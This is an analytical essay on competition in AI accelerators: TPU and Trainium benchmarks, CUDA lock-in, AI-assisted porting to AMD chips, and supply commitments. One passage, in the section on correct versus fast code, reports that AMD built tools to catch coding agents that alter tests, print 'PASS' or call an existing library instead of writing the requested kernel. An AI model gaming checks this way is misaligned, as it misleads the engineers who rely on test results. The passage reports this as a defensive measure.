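Google is arranging to sell its TPU chips through other companies. Oracle will offer them in its cloud from 2027, but EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026) notes that the two companies haven't disclosed how many or at what price. 财联社's *谷歌基础设施负责人：公司预计将建立更多合作伙伴关系来销售其TPU芯片* (2026) reports a similar arrangement with CruxAI, a company backed by the investment firm Blackstone, and says Google expects more. Each sale spreads the design cost over more chips, as Nvidia's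 sales do, but Google gives up computing power it could have used for its own models, often to rival labs.

Amazon bought the Israeli chip designer Annapurna Labs in 2015 and first used its chips to take over networking and storage work from ordinary server processors. It launched Inferentia, a chip for running models, in 2019 and announced Trainium a year later. Chen and Patel (2026) say in *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* that Anthropic runs production work on Trainium2 and Trainium3. Researchers had found Trainium less suitable for training because they constantly change their models' designs, and its software supported too few of those changes. The software has improved quickly but is still far less mature than CUDA.

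By the summer of 2026, Amazon's custom chips were bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $25 billion a year, and that rate was more than doubling annually (Chen, 2026, *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate*). That is about $6 billion a quarter, including chips other than Trainium, while Nvidia's data center business had revenue of $107.6 billion in its latest quarter. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Amazon will start selling Trainium3 for use outside its own cloud in 2027. Annapurna, Amazon's chip unit, has had its own profit and loss account since a reorganization in December 2025.

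### Performance per dollar

In his April interview with Patel, Huang complained that Trainium and TPU "won't come" to public benchmarks, and he challenged Amazon and Google to prove their cost claims there. Both companies have since taken part. In November Google (2026) published ten results from MLPerf, a training benchmark that Huang had named, covering both its seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, and Nvidia's Grace Blackwell. Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) report in *AWS Challenger* that Trainium3 and TPUs now also appear on SemiAnalysis's InferenceX, which measures the cost of running models. On some measures they match or beat the GB300, Nvidia's best system before Vera Rubin.

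The first independent results for Ironwood came out in September, in SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026). The firm ran the open-weight model Qwen 3.5 on Ironwood and on two versions of Nvidia's Blackwell, the B200 and B300, with all of them using the same 8-bit number format. Ironwood delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar. 卜, in *SemiAnalysis：谷歌TPU杀入英伟达腹地，Ironwood每美元性能最高领先B200 50%*, gives these costs per million tokens:

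| Condition | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each user receives 100 tokens a second | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Median response takes 20 seconds | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |

Ironwood's advantage comes mostly from price. When each user received 20 tokens a second, an Ironwood chip produced only about 5% more tokens than a B200, but 50% more per dollar. For Nvidia to match this by charging less, the total hourly cost of a B200 would need to fall by a third. If Nvidia's equipment makes up 70% of that cost, roughly in line with Huang's figures for a one-gigawatt site, the price of that equipment would have to fall by almost half. By this rough calculation, Nvidia's gross margin would drop from 75% to a little over 50%, close to AMD's. At 100 tokens a second, a price cut of about a quarter would be enough, and the margin would be about 66%. The cuts would have to be deeper if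 electricity and other companies' equipment account for more of the cost.

Google could also later raise the prices it charges outside customers. When SemiAnalysis used Google's own costs instead of an outside customer's, Ironwood's advantage over the B200 grew from 50% to 77%. This implies that an outside customer pays only about 17% more per chip-hour than Google does. Google may be keeping prices low while it builds a customer base.

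Nvidia still wins some comparisons. The B200 was reportedly the cheaper chip when responses took around 30 seconds. Ironwood also lacks built-in support for 4-bit numbers, which Nvidia's chips use to work faster. And a GB300 rack, which links 72 processors, delivered about 30% more per dollar over part of the range when some of its chips processed the prompts and others generated the answers, a setup SemiAnalysis had not yet tested on Ironwood.

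Amazon submitted its first Trainium3 results in late November to AgentX, a test that replays real coding sessions. In *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark*, Faisal (2026) describes a typical request as having about 142,000 input tokens and only 444 output tokens. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reports that Trainium3 led the GB300 by 4% in one comparison and delivered up to 2.28 times the performance per dollar overall, although the Nvidia system began answering sooner. These preview results don't include Nvidia's Vera Rubin.

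Including Vera Rubin could change the result. Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, quotes Amazon's estimate that Vera Rubin servers run models two and a half times as fast as GB300 servers. If that speedup held on AgentX, Vera Rubin would match even Trainium3's best result as long as it cost no more than about 10% extra per hour. Amazon may have caught up with GB300 just as Nvidia was replacing it.

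SemiAnalysis depends on chip companies and cloud providers to lend it the hardware it tests, which gives it some reason to stay on good terms with them. But it publishes its configurations, so others can check the results.

### Huang's case against custom chips

Huang told Patel that Anthropic was "a unique instance, not a trend", and accounted for all the growth in TPUs and Trainium. By his account, Google and Amazon had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic when Nvidia could not, and Anthropic used their chips in return. If he is right, Anthropic chose the chips more for the investment than for their quality.

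Meta is the best evidence against this view. It competes with Google for advertising and doesn't depend on Google's money, but it runs production work on TPUs. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) also lists Oracle and OpenAI as TPU customers, but the evidence for these two is weaker. Oracle plans to rent its TPUs to others, so its order doesn't show who will use them. For OpenAI, the article links to a job advertisement for an engineer to work on TPU software.

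Anthropic remains by far the largest outside customer for Google's TPUs. It has reportedly committed to more than a million of them, and SemiAnalysis expects it to use more than Google DeepMind by 2029. Vahdat counts nearly 100 TPU customers, including trading firms, retailers and universities, but most probably buy very little by comparison. Huang was right that TPU demand depends heavily on Anthropic, though wrong that it stopped there. This dependence is less reassuring for Nvidia than he made it sound, because only a handful of labs buy computing on this scale, so losing one matters.

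Huang also argued that custom chips save little money, because Nvidia's gross margin is about 70% and a supplier like Broadcom earns about 65%. If both chips have the same direct cost, Nvidia charges 3.3 times that cost and the custom supplier charges 2.9 times, so the custom chip is 14% cheaper. But Nvidia's latest margin is 74.8%, which doubles the saving to 28%. A company that would otherwise spend $20 billion a year with Nvidia would save $5.6 billion, enough to pay for a large design team. The saving is larger if the custom supplier has a margin below 65%, and Broadcom has told investors that its custom accelerators have lower margins than its other products. These figures assume that the custom chip does as much work as Nvidia's.

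Nvidia's sales are concentrated among the customers best able to develop their own chips. According to Patel, five hyperscalers account for 60% of its revenue. If they moved a quarter of their purchases to their own chips, Nvidia would lose 15% of its revenue, and its quarterly operating profit would fall by 17%, from $77.5 billion to about $64 billion. If Nvidia instead kept all the orders by cutting every customer's price by 15%, its operating profit would fall by 22%, to about $60 billion. The hyperscalers could therefore hurt Nvidia more by using their own chips to negotiate lower prices than by buying fewer chips from Nvidia.

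Huang replied to Patel that hyperscalers buy most of their Nvidia chips for outside customers, who ask for them by name. Amazon's plans support this claim. Haranas reports that its cloud division will add two million Nvidia GPUs over the next two years, even as it builds Trainium4. Nvidia's data center revenue also grew by 110% in a year when Google and Amazon were expanding their own chip programs. But the shortage of accelerators gave most customers little reason to choose between suppliers.

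Even people who think highly of TPUs expect Nvidia to stay ahead in volume. In a thought experiment for Sequoia, Dylan Patel imagined that in two years Google would make more than ten million TPUs a year, worth over $100 billion, and Nvidia would make tens of millions of GPUs, worth over $500 billion.

### How Intel lost its lead

Intel shows that high fixed costs do not always protect a market leader. It dominated the market for personal computer and server processors for decades, and its factories were ahead of everyone else's until the mid-2010s. In 2020 it spent $13.6 billion on research and development, nearly seven times as much as AMD. Yet AMD's share of the server processor market rose from about 1% in 2017 to more than a quarter in 2025.

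Intel had planned to introduce its 10-nanometre process in 2016 but didn't reach volume production until 2019. It had tried to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area without using extreme ultraviolet light, which can print finer patterns. Its engineers had to print the finest layers in several passes, and each pass added chances for error. Intel designed its processors around its own factories, so the processors were late too.

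TSMC gained experience from enormous orders for phone chips, especially Apple's. AMD had no factories of its own, but it could buy the resulting process without matching Intel's whole budget, because TSMC spread the cost of manufacturing research over many customers. Google relies on TSMC and Broadcom in the same way. Nvidia also uses TSMC, so it avoids the risk of its own factories falling behind, but Google can buy the same manufacturing processes.

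Money doesn't guarantee entry into the accelerator market either. Intel paid $2 billion for the accelerator designer Habana Labs in 2019. In 2024 it missed a target of $500 million in yearly sales for Habana's Gaudi chips, and in January 2025 it decided not to sell their planned successor, Falcon Shores. Intel could afford the fixed costs, but unlike Google, it had no large AI business of its own that could use early versions of its chips.

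### After Huang

Intel's decisions about its 10-nanometre process took years to affect its market share, and any mistakes Nvidia makes now would also take years to affect its own. This makes it hard to judge a chip company's recent decisions by its current market share.

Kerravala argues that Nvidia's moat lies in the systems, software and supply chain it has built around its chips, and that this view is so far holding up in its first real test, Huang's departure. The evidence is still limited, because the record quarter ended on 25 October, before he left. The higher sales forecast does suggest that thousands of engineers can carry out an existing plan without him. If Nvidia keeps its staff and delivers Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028, that will be much stronger evidence. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, has acknowledged "diverse opinions" among employees.

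Some of Huang's contributions are harder to schedule. He told Patel that Nvidia had supported CUDA for 20 years and lost money on it for most of that time, which a more cautious chief executive might not have done. He also said that he had personally persuaded the heads of suppliers to expand, and that Nvidia and TSMC had worked together for almost 30 years without a legal contract. Arrangements like these depend partly on trust between individuals. Kerravala reports that TSMC's leaders visited Nvidia's offices in the week of the results.

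Nvidia's hardest test is whether it can choose the right architecture without Huang, and the length of the development cycle determines when that test will come. If its engineers begin planning a new chip in 2027, customers will probably receive it between late 2029 and 2031.

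## Software and network effects around Nvidia's chips

A rival that builds a good accelerator still has to get customers' programs running well on it. Developers have written most AI software for Nvidia's chips using CUDA, the programming platform Nvidia released in 2007 and has extended since. Moving that software to another chip takes time and money. The expense can keep a small company from switching, but it is tiny compared with what the largest buyers spend on chips.

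### From PyTorch to the chip

CUDA is a collection of software that includes a programming language. AMD's equivalent, ROCm, has a counterpart for each part of CUDA.

| Part | What it does | Nvidia | AMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Lets programmers write code for the GPU | CUDA C++ | HIP |
| Compiler | Turns that code into instructions for a particular chip | nvcc | hipcc |
| Libraries | Supply ready-made, tuned operations | cuBLAS, cuDNN | hipBLASLt, MIOpen |
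| Communication | Moves data between GPUs | NCCL | RCCL |
| Debugging and profiling | Finds errors and slow code | cuda-gdb, Nsight | rocgdb, ROCm profilers |

When a researcher multiplies two matrices in PyTorch, the most popular framework for building AI models, the software checks where the matrices are stored. If they are in an Nvidia GPU's memory, PyTorch calls Nvidia's cuBLAS library, which picks a suitable kernel (a small program that runs on the GPU). The driver then sends the kernel's instructions to the GPU. Nvidia's engineers have tuned these kernels for each generation of chip.

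The researcher's line of code isn't specific to Nvidia. In the AMD version of PyTorch, the same line calls AMD's library, and PyTorch uses the device name "cuda" for AMD's GPUs so that existing programs don't need editing. A model built entirely from common operations can therefore move from Nvidia's GPUs to AMD's fairly easily.

Moving software from Nvidia's chips to another company's is harder when it relies on a special kernel, written because the common operations were too slow. FlashAttention, a well-known example, computes attention (the step in which a model relates tokens to each other) with less traffic to and from memory. Its fast version is written in CUDA C++, which Nvidia's compiler turns into an intermediate language called PTX and then into machine instructions. AMD's chips can't run PTX or Nvidia's machine instructions. AMD's tools can translate much of the original source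 code, but a programmer may still have to redesign the kernel. For example, Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, while AMD's data center GPUs up to the MI355X run them in groups of 64, so a kernel that relies on groups of 32 can be slow or give wrong answers on those AMD chips.

Large models also run on many GPUs at once, and PyTorch uses Nvidia's NCCL library to move data between them. A customer who switches from Nvidia to another company's chips has to replace this communication software too, and some of its faults appear only when many machines run together.

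Portable software reduces how much code depends on one chip. In Triton, a language that OpenAI released in 2021, the programmer describes what to do with a block of data and the compiler arranges the threads and memory. Triton works on Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs, and PyTorch's compiler can generate Triton code automatically. Serving engines such as vLLM and SGLang, which run a trained model for many users, also support chips from several companies. But the same Triton program can be fast on one chip and slow on another, because the best block size depends on the hardware.

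### How installed chips attract software

CUDA's indirect network effect comes from developers who write software for other people to use. An improved kernel that costs $1 million to write and reduces its users' computing costs by 1% is worth writing if those users spend at least $100 million on computing. Nvidia's data center revenue is more than twelve times AMD's, even though AMD's includes server processors. If both companies' customers adopted the kernel at the same rate, the Nvidia version would save about twelve times as much money, so most developers would write it first. Nvidia's chips then have more software, which gives the next buyer a reason to choose them.

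The Next Web's *Nvidia's real moat was never the chips. AI has started rewriting it* also points to the millions of lines of in-house code that companies have built on CUDA, and notes that Amazon once described CUDA in its own documents as a major roadblock to the adoption of Amazon's chips. In-house code creates a one-time switching cost for a company that moves to other chips. The network effect is harder to escape because new models and tools keep appearing on Nvidia's chips first, and someone has to adapt each one to run on a rival's.

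### When switching pays

Moving to another chip pays when

annual chip spending × saving per unit of useful work × years of use > one-off cost of porting.

The table uses a porting cost of $20 million, enough to pay for forty specialists for a year at $500,000 each, and a saving of 20%. The last column shows the result if AI agents cut that cost by 90%.

| Annual chip spending | Annual saving | Time to recover $20 million | Time to recover $2 million |
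|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $2 million | 10 years | 1 year |
| $100 million | $20 million | 1 year | 5 weeks |
| $10 billion | $2 billion | 4 days | 9 hours |

If the chips last five years, the smallest buyer never recovers the $20 million cost of porting its software. It would have to spend at least $20 million a year on chips to break even on the port. It also has to maintain the new software, and if that costs more than $2 million a year, switching loses money even if the port is free.

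The saving has to be measured per unit of useful work because a cheaper chip with poor software may do less work. If a rival's chip costs 40% less and does 75% as much work, each unit of work costs 0.60/0.75 = 80% as much, which is the 20% saving in the table. If poor software limits the chip to 60% as much work, there is no saving.

For the biggest buyers, delay costs much more than the engineering work. A company that could save $2 billion a year loses about $167 million in savings for every month the port takes. Over nine months, that would come to $1.5 billion, 75 times the $20 million it spends on the work. Agents therefore help large buyers mainly by finishing the port sooner, while small buyers benefit mainly because the port is cheaper.

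Anthropic buys computing on this scale. Its computing bill was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). If it moved a tenth of that computing and saved 20% on that portion, it would recover $20 million in about three weeks.

While interviewing Dylan Patel, Sonya Huang, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia, argued that there are perhaps ten model companies and they can write their own kernels, whereas the case for CUDA had assumed tens of thousands of big customers who needed it. Hyperscalers can port their own work quickly, but they still need Nvidia's chips for tenants who bring their own CUDA code.

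### AMD's software from 2024 to 2026

AMD is the best test of how much Nvidia's software protects it, because AMD sells general-purpose GPUs to the same customers. SemiAnalysis has tested AMD's software repeatedly and become steadily more optimistic about it. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026), in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, recall that SemiAnalysis gave AMD a 0% chance of closing the gap in its first article on the subject. AMD's software was broken then, and for many months SemiAnalysis reported more bugs in it than anyone else.

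By April 2025 AMD had improved the libraries that run models. SemiAnalysis thought AMD had a real chance of competing with Nvidia, but found that it lacked good support for several ways of serving models across many machines. Two months later, Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) judged that AMD's MI355X could compete with Nvidia's eight-GPU servers on small and medium models, but not with Nvidia's 72-GPU racks on the largest ones.

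In July 2026 Shan and colleagues became more optimistic about AMD, giving it "a great chance of success" if it sped up production of its new Helios rack and gave its own programmers enough GPUs. AMD's performance on the Chinese open-weight model MiniMax M3 had caught up with that of Nvidia's B200. On another such model, Kimi K2.5, software fixes had made responses up to 18 times as fast in under a month, though a gain that large also shows how poor performance had been before.

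AMD was still behind when customers combined several optimizations. Before March 2026, one combination made DeepSeek-R1 score almost zero on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, though the model scored above 95% without it. A separate bug produced fluent but wrong answers because a program read memory before any data had been written to it. AMD fixed both. In July, one setup's score still fell from the normal 94% to about 80% when it handled 64 requests at once, and AMD had declined to prioritize a fix. Customers who measured only speed would have missed all of these faults.

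AMD needs new kernels for the MI455X, the GPU in Helios, because its instruction set is completely different from the MI355X's, and AMD has to test them on both chips. Nvidia can reuse more of its software because Rubin's instructions are much like Blackwell's. In July, the main serving engines could run some models on a single MI455X server, but AMD had not finished the software for spreading a model's parts across many servers.

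SemiAnalysis staff advise AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, and contribute fixes to the software they test, so they are not detached observers. But they also criticize AMD's management at length in the same article.

### What Claude ported

At an AMD event in July 2026, Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief compute officer, described an unusual port to AMD hardware. According to Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026), one engineer connected a rack of AMD MI355X GPUs to Claude, told it to get the machine running, and left for the weekend. Brown said the performance of Anthropic's leading model on the rack kept improving over the weekend, but he gave no figure. Anthropic had declined AMD's offer to send engineers. Shan and colleagues add that Claude was setting up Anthropic's inference software, which runs trained models.

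Anthropic gave investors more details in November, before its stock market listing. Sina's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview took about three days to adapt prompt processing for one internal model to the MI355X, instead of the usual six to twelve months. Claude ported or wrote nearly all the kernels with little human help and reached what Anthropic considered usable performance. Downing's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (2026) reports the same claim. Anthropic may have been describing the weekend Brown had talked about, since the chip and the length of time match.

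A footnote in Anthropic's presentation limited the claim to prompt processing, so the claim did not cover training or the rest of serving a model. Generating answers depends more on memory and, for the largest models, on communication between chips, where AMD's software has been weakest. "Usable" also does not establish how the MI355X compared with an Nvidia chip, and that comparison determines whether switching saves money.

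Anthropic had reasons to present the result favorably, since it was selling shares and its main product writes code. But it also backed the claim with a large order. The day before Brown spoke, Anthropic and AMD announced a deal for up to two gigawatts of MI450-series GPUs, which include the MI455X. AMD said the deal built on Anthropic's existing use of the MI355X.

Agents have written this kind of software elsewhere too. Jeremy Nixon, a former Google Brain researcher who founded the startup Infinity, told Business Insider that his team had used agents to rebuild CUDA-like software for the chip company D-Matrix in about ten hours. Shan and colleagues used agents to fix faults in the serving engines as soon as new models came out. They say a team of two and a half engineers could not have done this three to six months earlier.

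### Correct code and fast code

Chris Lattner, whose company Modular makes software that runs on several kinds of chip, calls the excitement about agents "very overblown". He told The Next Web that writing code is a small part of the job and that the hard part is tuning it for production. Bing Xu, who sold a chip-software startup to Nvidia, thinks checking the code is now the biggest bottleneck.

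One of AMD's AI agents, GEAK, rewrote a kernel and made a whole workload about 22% faster on the MI355X, but its gains on another type of kernel stalled at around 10%. To stop agents from cheating, AMD's engineers built tools that undo any changes an agent makes to the tests and catch agents that print "PASS" or call an existing library when the task is to write a faster kernel. AMD has since packaged some of its optimization software as ROCm.AI, which also works with coding assistants such as Claude and Codex (AMD, 2026).

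Chip companies need more GPUs for software development when their engineers use coding agents, because each agent needs GPUs to test its code and one engineer may run dozens of agents at once. Shan and colleagues estimate that AMD has less than a tenth of Nvidia's stable GPU capacity for internal development. AMD's managers took machines away from the team working on vLLM, which set back its testing. Nvidia used to have an advantage in engineers and may now have one in test machines, though AMD could fix that by keeping more of its own chips for development.

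Nvidia also uses coding agents to build CUDA faster, but this doesn't necessarily preserve its lead. If AMD is a year's work behind and agents make both companies ten times as fast, AMD can do that work in about five weeks, and customers may be willing to wait that long. Nvidia would stay a year ahead only if it used its agents to add ten times as much useful software, and customers may not need that much.

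### Models designed around Nvidia's chips

Dylan Patel thinks Nvidia benefits because developers of open-weight models design them for its GPUs, and he told Sequoia that what people call the CUDA moat "is not actually anything to do with CUDA". Developers choose the sizes of a model's matrices, for example, to fit the GPU's arithmetic units. DeepSeek designed its V4 model for Nvidia's Blackwell and a Huawei chip. A company that downloads a model designed for Nvidia's chips has a reason to rent them even if it never writes a CUDA kernel.

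Using an AI agent to port the kernels to another chip can't remove this advantage, because the sizes of the model's matrices would still suit that chip poorly. Changing those sizes generally means retraining the model. Large labs can avoid the problem by designing their next model for the chips they plan to use. Google could also release good open models designed for its TPUs, which Patel thinks would draw users to TPUs in the same way.

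AMD has instead made its chip more like Nvidia's. The MI455X runs threads in groups of 32, moves data much as Nvidia's Hopper does, and supports NVFP4, the 4-bit number format Nvidia introduced with Blackwell. Models designed for Nvidia's GPUs should therefore fit it better than they fit a TPU. This makes the advantage Patel describes much weaker against AMD than against Google, as long as AMD keeps up with Nvidia's changes.

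### The network between chips

Many of the largest models use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many parts, or experts. Most layers of DeepSeek-R1 have 256 experts each. Each GPU has to hold 32 of a layer's experts if eight GPUs share them, but only four if 64 GPUs do, which leaves more memory for users' conversations. But the GPUs then have to send tokens to one another constantly, so the network has to be very fast. Nvidia reports that spreading another DeepSeek model across more GPUs produced up to 2.28 times as much output per GPU.

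Nvidia connects 72 GPUs in a rack through NVLink, a network with its own switches. AMD's chips up to the MI355X could be connected at comparable speeds only in groups of eight, which helps explain why they couldn't match Nvidia's racks on the largest models. Google's network has no switches and can join about 8,000 TPUs, though data may have to pass through other chips on the way.

Helios is AMD's first rack to connect 72 GPUs, and it has had trouble with the connections. AMD doesn't make a suitable switch, so it buys switches from Broadcom, the only company selling one fast enough. Shan and colleagues report that up to 85% of the links between GPUs and switches need extra chips to restore the signal, with over 550 of these chips per rack. The switch trays also contain 1,728 cables, any of which can fail during assembly. Nvidia had similar problems with cables in its GB200 racks and designed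 the cables out of Vera Rubin. By the time it announced the change, AMD could no longer do the same for Helios.

AI agents can do little about weak signals and bad cables. A rival needs years to develop better network hardware, as it does for the accelerator. The software that uses the network is easier to share. In June 2026 Nvidia accepted code from AMD into NIXL, its open-source library for moving data between machines that serve models, so AMD no longer has to maintain a separate version.

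### How AMD pays for large customers

AMD has signed deals for up to six gigawatts of computing capacity with OpenAI, six with Meta and two with Anthropic. Under its agreement, OpenAI can receive up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10% of the company, for almost nothing. If AMD's share price reaches $600, all 160 million would be worth $96 billion. Shan and colleagues calculate that at that price, if OpenAI and Meta buy enough computing, the shares they receive could be worth about 105% of what they pay for the racks.

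Companies often subsidize early customers to break into a market with network effects. AMD did this in its deals with OpenAI and Meta by offering them new shares, which dilute existing shareholders. The deals are therefore weak evidence that AMD's products would win at full price.

Anthropic's deal with AMD is better evidence. James (2026), in *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs*, reports that AMD will invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Jensen Huang estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs $50–60 billion, so two gigawatts would cost $100–120 billion. The investment is at most about 5% of that, and AMD gets shares in return. Anthropic probably wouldn't have chosen a much worse chip to get such an investment. However, the first gigawatt isn't due until the first half of 2027, and the deal is for "up to" two gigawatts, so it could end up smaller.

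Microsoft is also returning to AMD. It stopped buying AMD's accelerators after the MI300X because of unreliable memory and poor software, but now plans to deploy Helios racks. Shan and colleagues expect OpenAI to be the main user of those racks, so the order may be weak evidence of demand from Microsoft's smaller cloud customers.

Large orders may also help AMD's revenue more than its network effect. Patel points out that OpenAI made its own version of PyTorch long ago and that the big labs rely little on open-source software. If their engineers write excellent kernels for AMD's chips but keep them private, a startup choosing a GPU gains nothing from that work.

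### Hugging Face and the antitrust cases

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, for $12.93 billion, about ten days of Nvidia's revenue. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* (2026) lists $11.9 billion for the company and $1 billion to retain its staff, and gives the first half of 2027 as the expected closing date. According to Nvidia, more than 18 million people use the site to share more than three million models.

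Nvidia has promised that nobody will need its chips to build on Hugging Face or deploy models from it, and that the site will keep supporting other accelerators. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) nevertheless describes the purchase as a way for Nvidia to increase its control over AI software. Nvidia could keep its promise and still benefit from small decisions, such as which chip the site suggests by default or which version of a model its engineers tune first. Small customers would be the most likely to follow those defaults, and porting costs matter most to them.

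AMD, Intel and Qualcomm all invested in Hugging Face's latest funding round (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face*, 2026), so some of what Nvidia pays will go to its competitors. Those three companies will lose their stake in a neutral place to distribute models for their chips.

French competition officials searched Nvidia's local offices in 2023, and in 2024 the French competition authority said it was concerned about the industry's dependence on CUDA. The press reported the same year that the US Justice Department was asking whether Nvidia penalized customers who also bought from rivals.

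China's case is about tying, mainly of hardware. Its market regulator approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020 on condition that Nvidia didn't force customers to buy GPUs and networking equipment together. In September 2025 the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the antimonopoly law and the conditions of that approval, and said it would investigate further. By late 2025 neither the French nor the Chinese authority had announced a final decision, and the Justice Department had not filed a case.

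The clearest restriction on the software itself is a clause in CUDA's license that forbids users from reverse-engineering the compiler's output to run it on other companies' chips. A regulator could order Nvidia to drop that clause, which would help customers who have only the compiled version of a program. Customers with the source code can already port it, with or without a coding agent. No order against Nvidia would make outside developers write for AMD first.

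## Scarce components and advance purchases

A company with a good chip and working software still has to buy the parts, and in 2026 even Nvidia can't get enough of them. In August it forecast revenue growth of about 70% for the year to January 2028, although its customers' forecasts pointed to a doubling. *Nvidia caps its own growth at 70%* (Hsiao, 2026) explains that the forecast was an estimate of supply, not demand. Nvidia has since raised the forecast to 75%. On 1 December its CFO, Kress, confirmed the new figure and said demand still exceeded supply (EconoTimes, *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return*, 2026).

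### Parts and power

The table lists the main inputs to an accelerator and to the data center that houses it. The times are rough, and those for power equipment come from reports by utilities, manufacturers and analysts in 2024 and 2025.

| Input | Purpose | Main suppliers | Time to add or obtain more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge wafers | Carry the processors | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel far behind | 2–4 years for a new factory |
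| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines | Print the finest patterns on wafers | ASML | 1–2 years from order |
| HBM | Feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 3–5 years for a new factory |
| Advanced packaging | Joins the processor to its HBM | TSMC, Amkor, SPIL | 1–3 years |
| Substrates | Connect the package to the circuit board | Ibiden, Unimicron, Kinsus, Samsung Electro-Mechanics | About 2 years |
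| Grid connection | Brings power to the site | The local utility | 2–7 years |
| Gas turbines | Generate power on site | GE Vernova, Siemens Energy, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries | 3–7 years |
| Large transformers | Change the voltage | Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy and others | 2–4 years |

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of EUV machines. TSMC needs them to make processors, and memory makers increasingly need them too, so a shortage would hold back production of both processors and memory. Micron recently signed a multi-year agreement with ASML to secure its supply.

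TSMC has little capacity left at its newest factories to shift from phones to AI. Patel cited a SemiAnalysis estimate that AI would take 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity in 2026 and 86% in 2027. At 86%, displacing every other customer would give AI companies only about a sixth more 3-nanometre wafers. Further growth would require new capacity or newer processes.

Memory factories are slow to build. Micron broke ground in Idaho in 2022 and expects the first wafers from its new factory there in mid-2027, according to its June 2026 earnings call (*MU Q3 2026 Earnings*). A second Idaho factory should follow in late 2028. The company blames long construction times, permits, energy infrastructure and a shortage of skilled workers. Buying an existing building is quicker, and Micron expects meaningful shipments from a newly acquired site in Taiwan by mid-2027.

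Power can hold up a project even when the chips are ready. In NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Huang said that land, power and a building shell were often "a couple, two, three years out". A developer can avoid waiting for the grid by generating its own electricity, but then it has to wait for turbines.

### How an advance purchase works

In an advance purchase, the buyer promises to buy a set quantity over several years, and the supplier uses that promise to justify new capacity. Micron had signed 16 such contracts by June 2026. Most run from 2026 to the end of 2030 and are take-or-pay, so the customer must pay for the agreed volume even if it no longer wants the memory.

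The largest contracts also keep the price between a floor and a ceiling as it follows the market each quarter, according to Futurum Group's *Micron Q3 FY 2026*. Micron set the ceiling for existing products at the market price in the second quarter of 2026. Customers have promised about $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit, in which a bank guarantees payment. Micron returns the deposits late in the contract, but a customer that leaves early loses its money, according to Fortune (2026).

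Some of Nvidia's agreements go further and pay for factories that will serve only Nvidia. Supply Chain Market's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners To Support AI Infrastructure Buildout* (2026) gives the details of several:

| Supplier | What Nvidia provides | What the supplier adds | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amkor | Nearly $3 billion in agreements, including prepayments | Packaging in Arizona and South Korea | Over several years |
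| SPIL | Funding of several billion dollars | Packaging lines in Taiwan dedicated to Nvidia | By mid-2029 |
| Kinsus | A multi-year agreement | More than 3.5 times its current substrate capacity for Nvidia | Third quarter of 2028 |

Nvidia made similar agreements in October for chip testing and optical components. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes the company as reserving capacity at nearly every stage of production.

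Suppose a rival finishes a good accelerator in 2027 and wants to sell a million in 2028 at $20,000 each. The parts cost $10,000 per accelerator, and the company spends $3 billion a year on design, so its profit that year would be $7 billion. At eight stacks of HBM per accelerator, it needs eight million stacks. If memory makers can produce 100 million stacks that year but have promised 90 million to others, the rival has to compete for the remaining ten million. If it gets four million, it can build only 500,000 accelerators, and its profit falls to $2 billion. It may also have to pay for any packaging it reserved for the other 500,000 and can no longer use.

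Suppliers prefer to expand capacity for Nvidia because they expect it to sell whatever it makes with their parts. Huang told Patel that this was why they would invest for him "and not someone else". A newcomer could offer the same price per part, but its supplier would take a greater risk that the accelerator wouldn't sell.

### From $100 billion to $390 billion

In an April 2026 interview with Huang, Patel cited nearly $100 billion of signed purchase commitments in Nvidia's latest filings and a SemiAnalysis forecast that the total would reach $250 billion. Nvidia's commitments had passed $250 billion by late July.

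| Date | Supply commitments | Revenue in the quarter | Commitments as a multiple of quarterly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 April 2026 | $119 billion | $81.6 billion | 1.5 |
| Late July 2026 | $279 billion | $96.2 billion | 2.9 |
| 25 October 2026 | $390 billion | $115.8 billion | 3.4 |

Memory accounts for most of the increase in Nvidia's supply commitments. 정 (2026), in *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달"*, attributes the July figure mainly to long-term contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Scott (2026), in the *Foreign Policy Journal*, reports that memory also made up most of the $111 billion added in the next three months. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports a total of $540 billion, including Nvidia's commitments to its customers.

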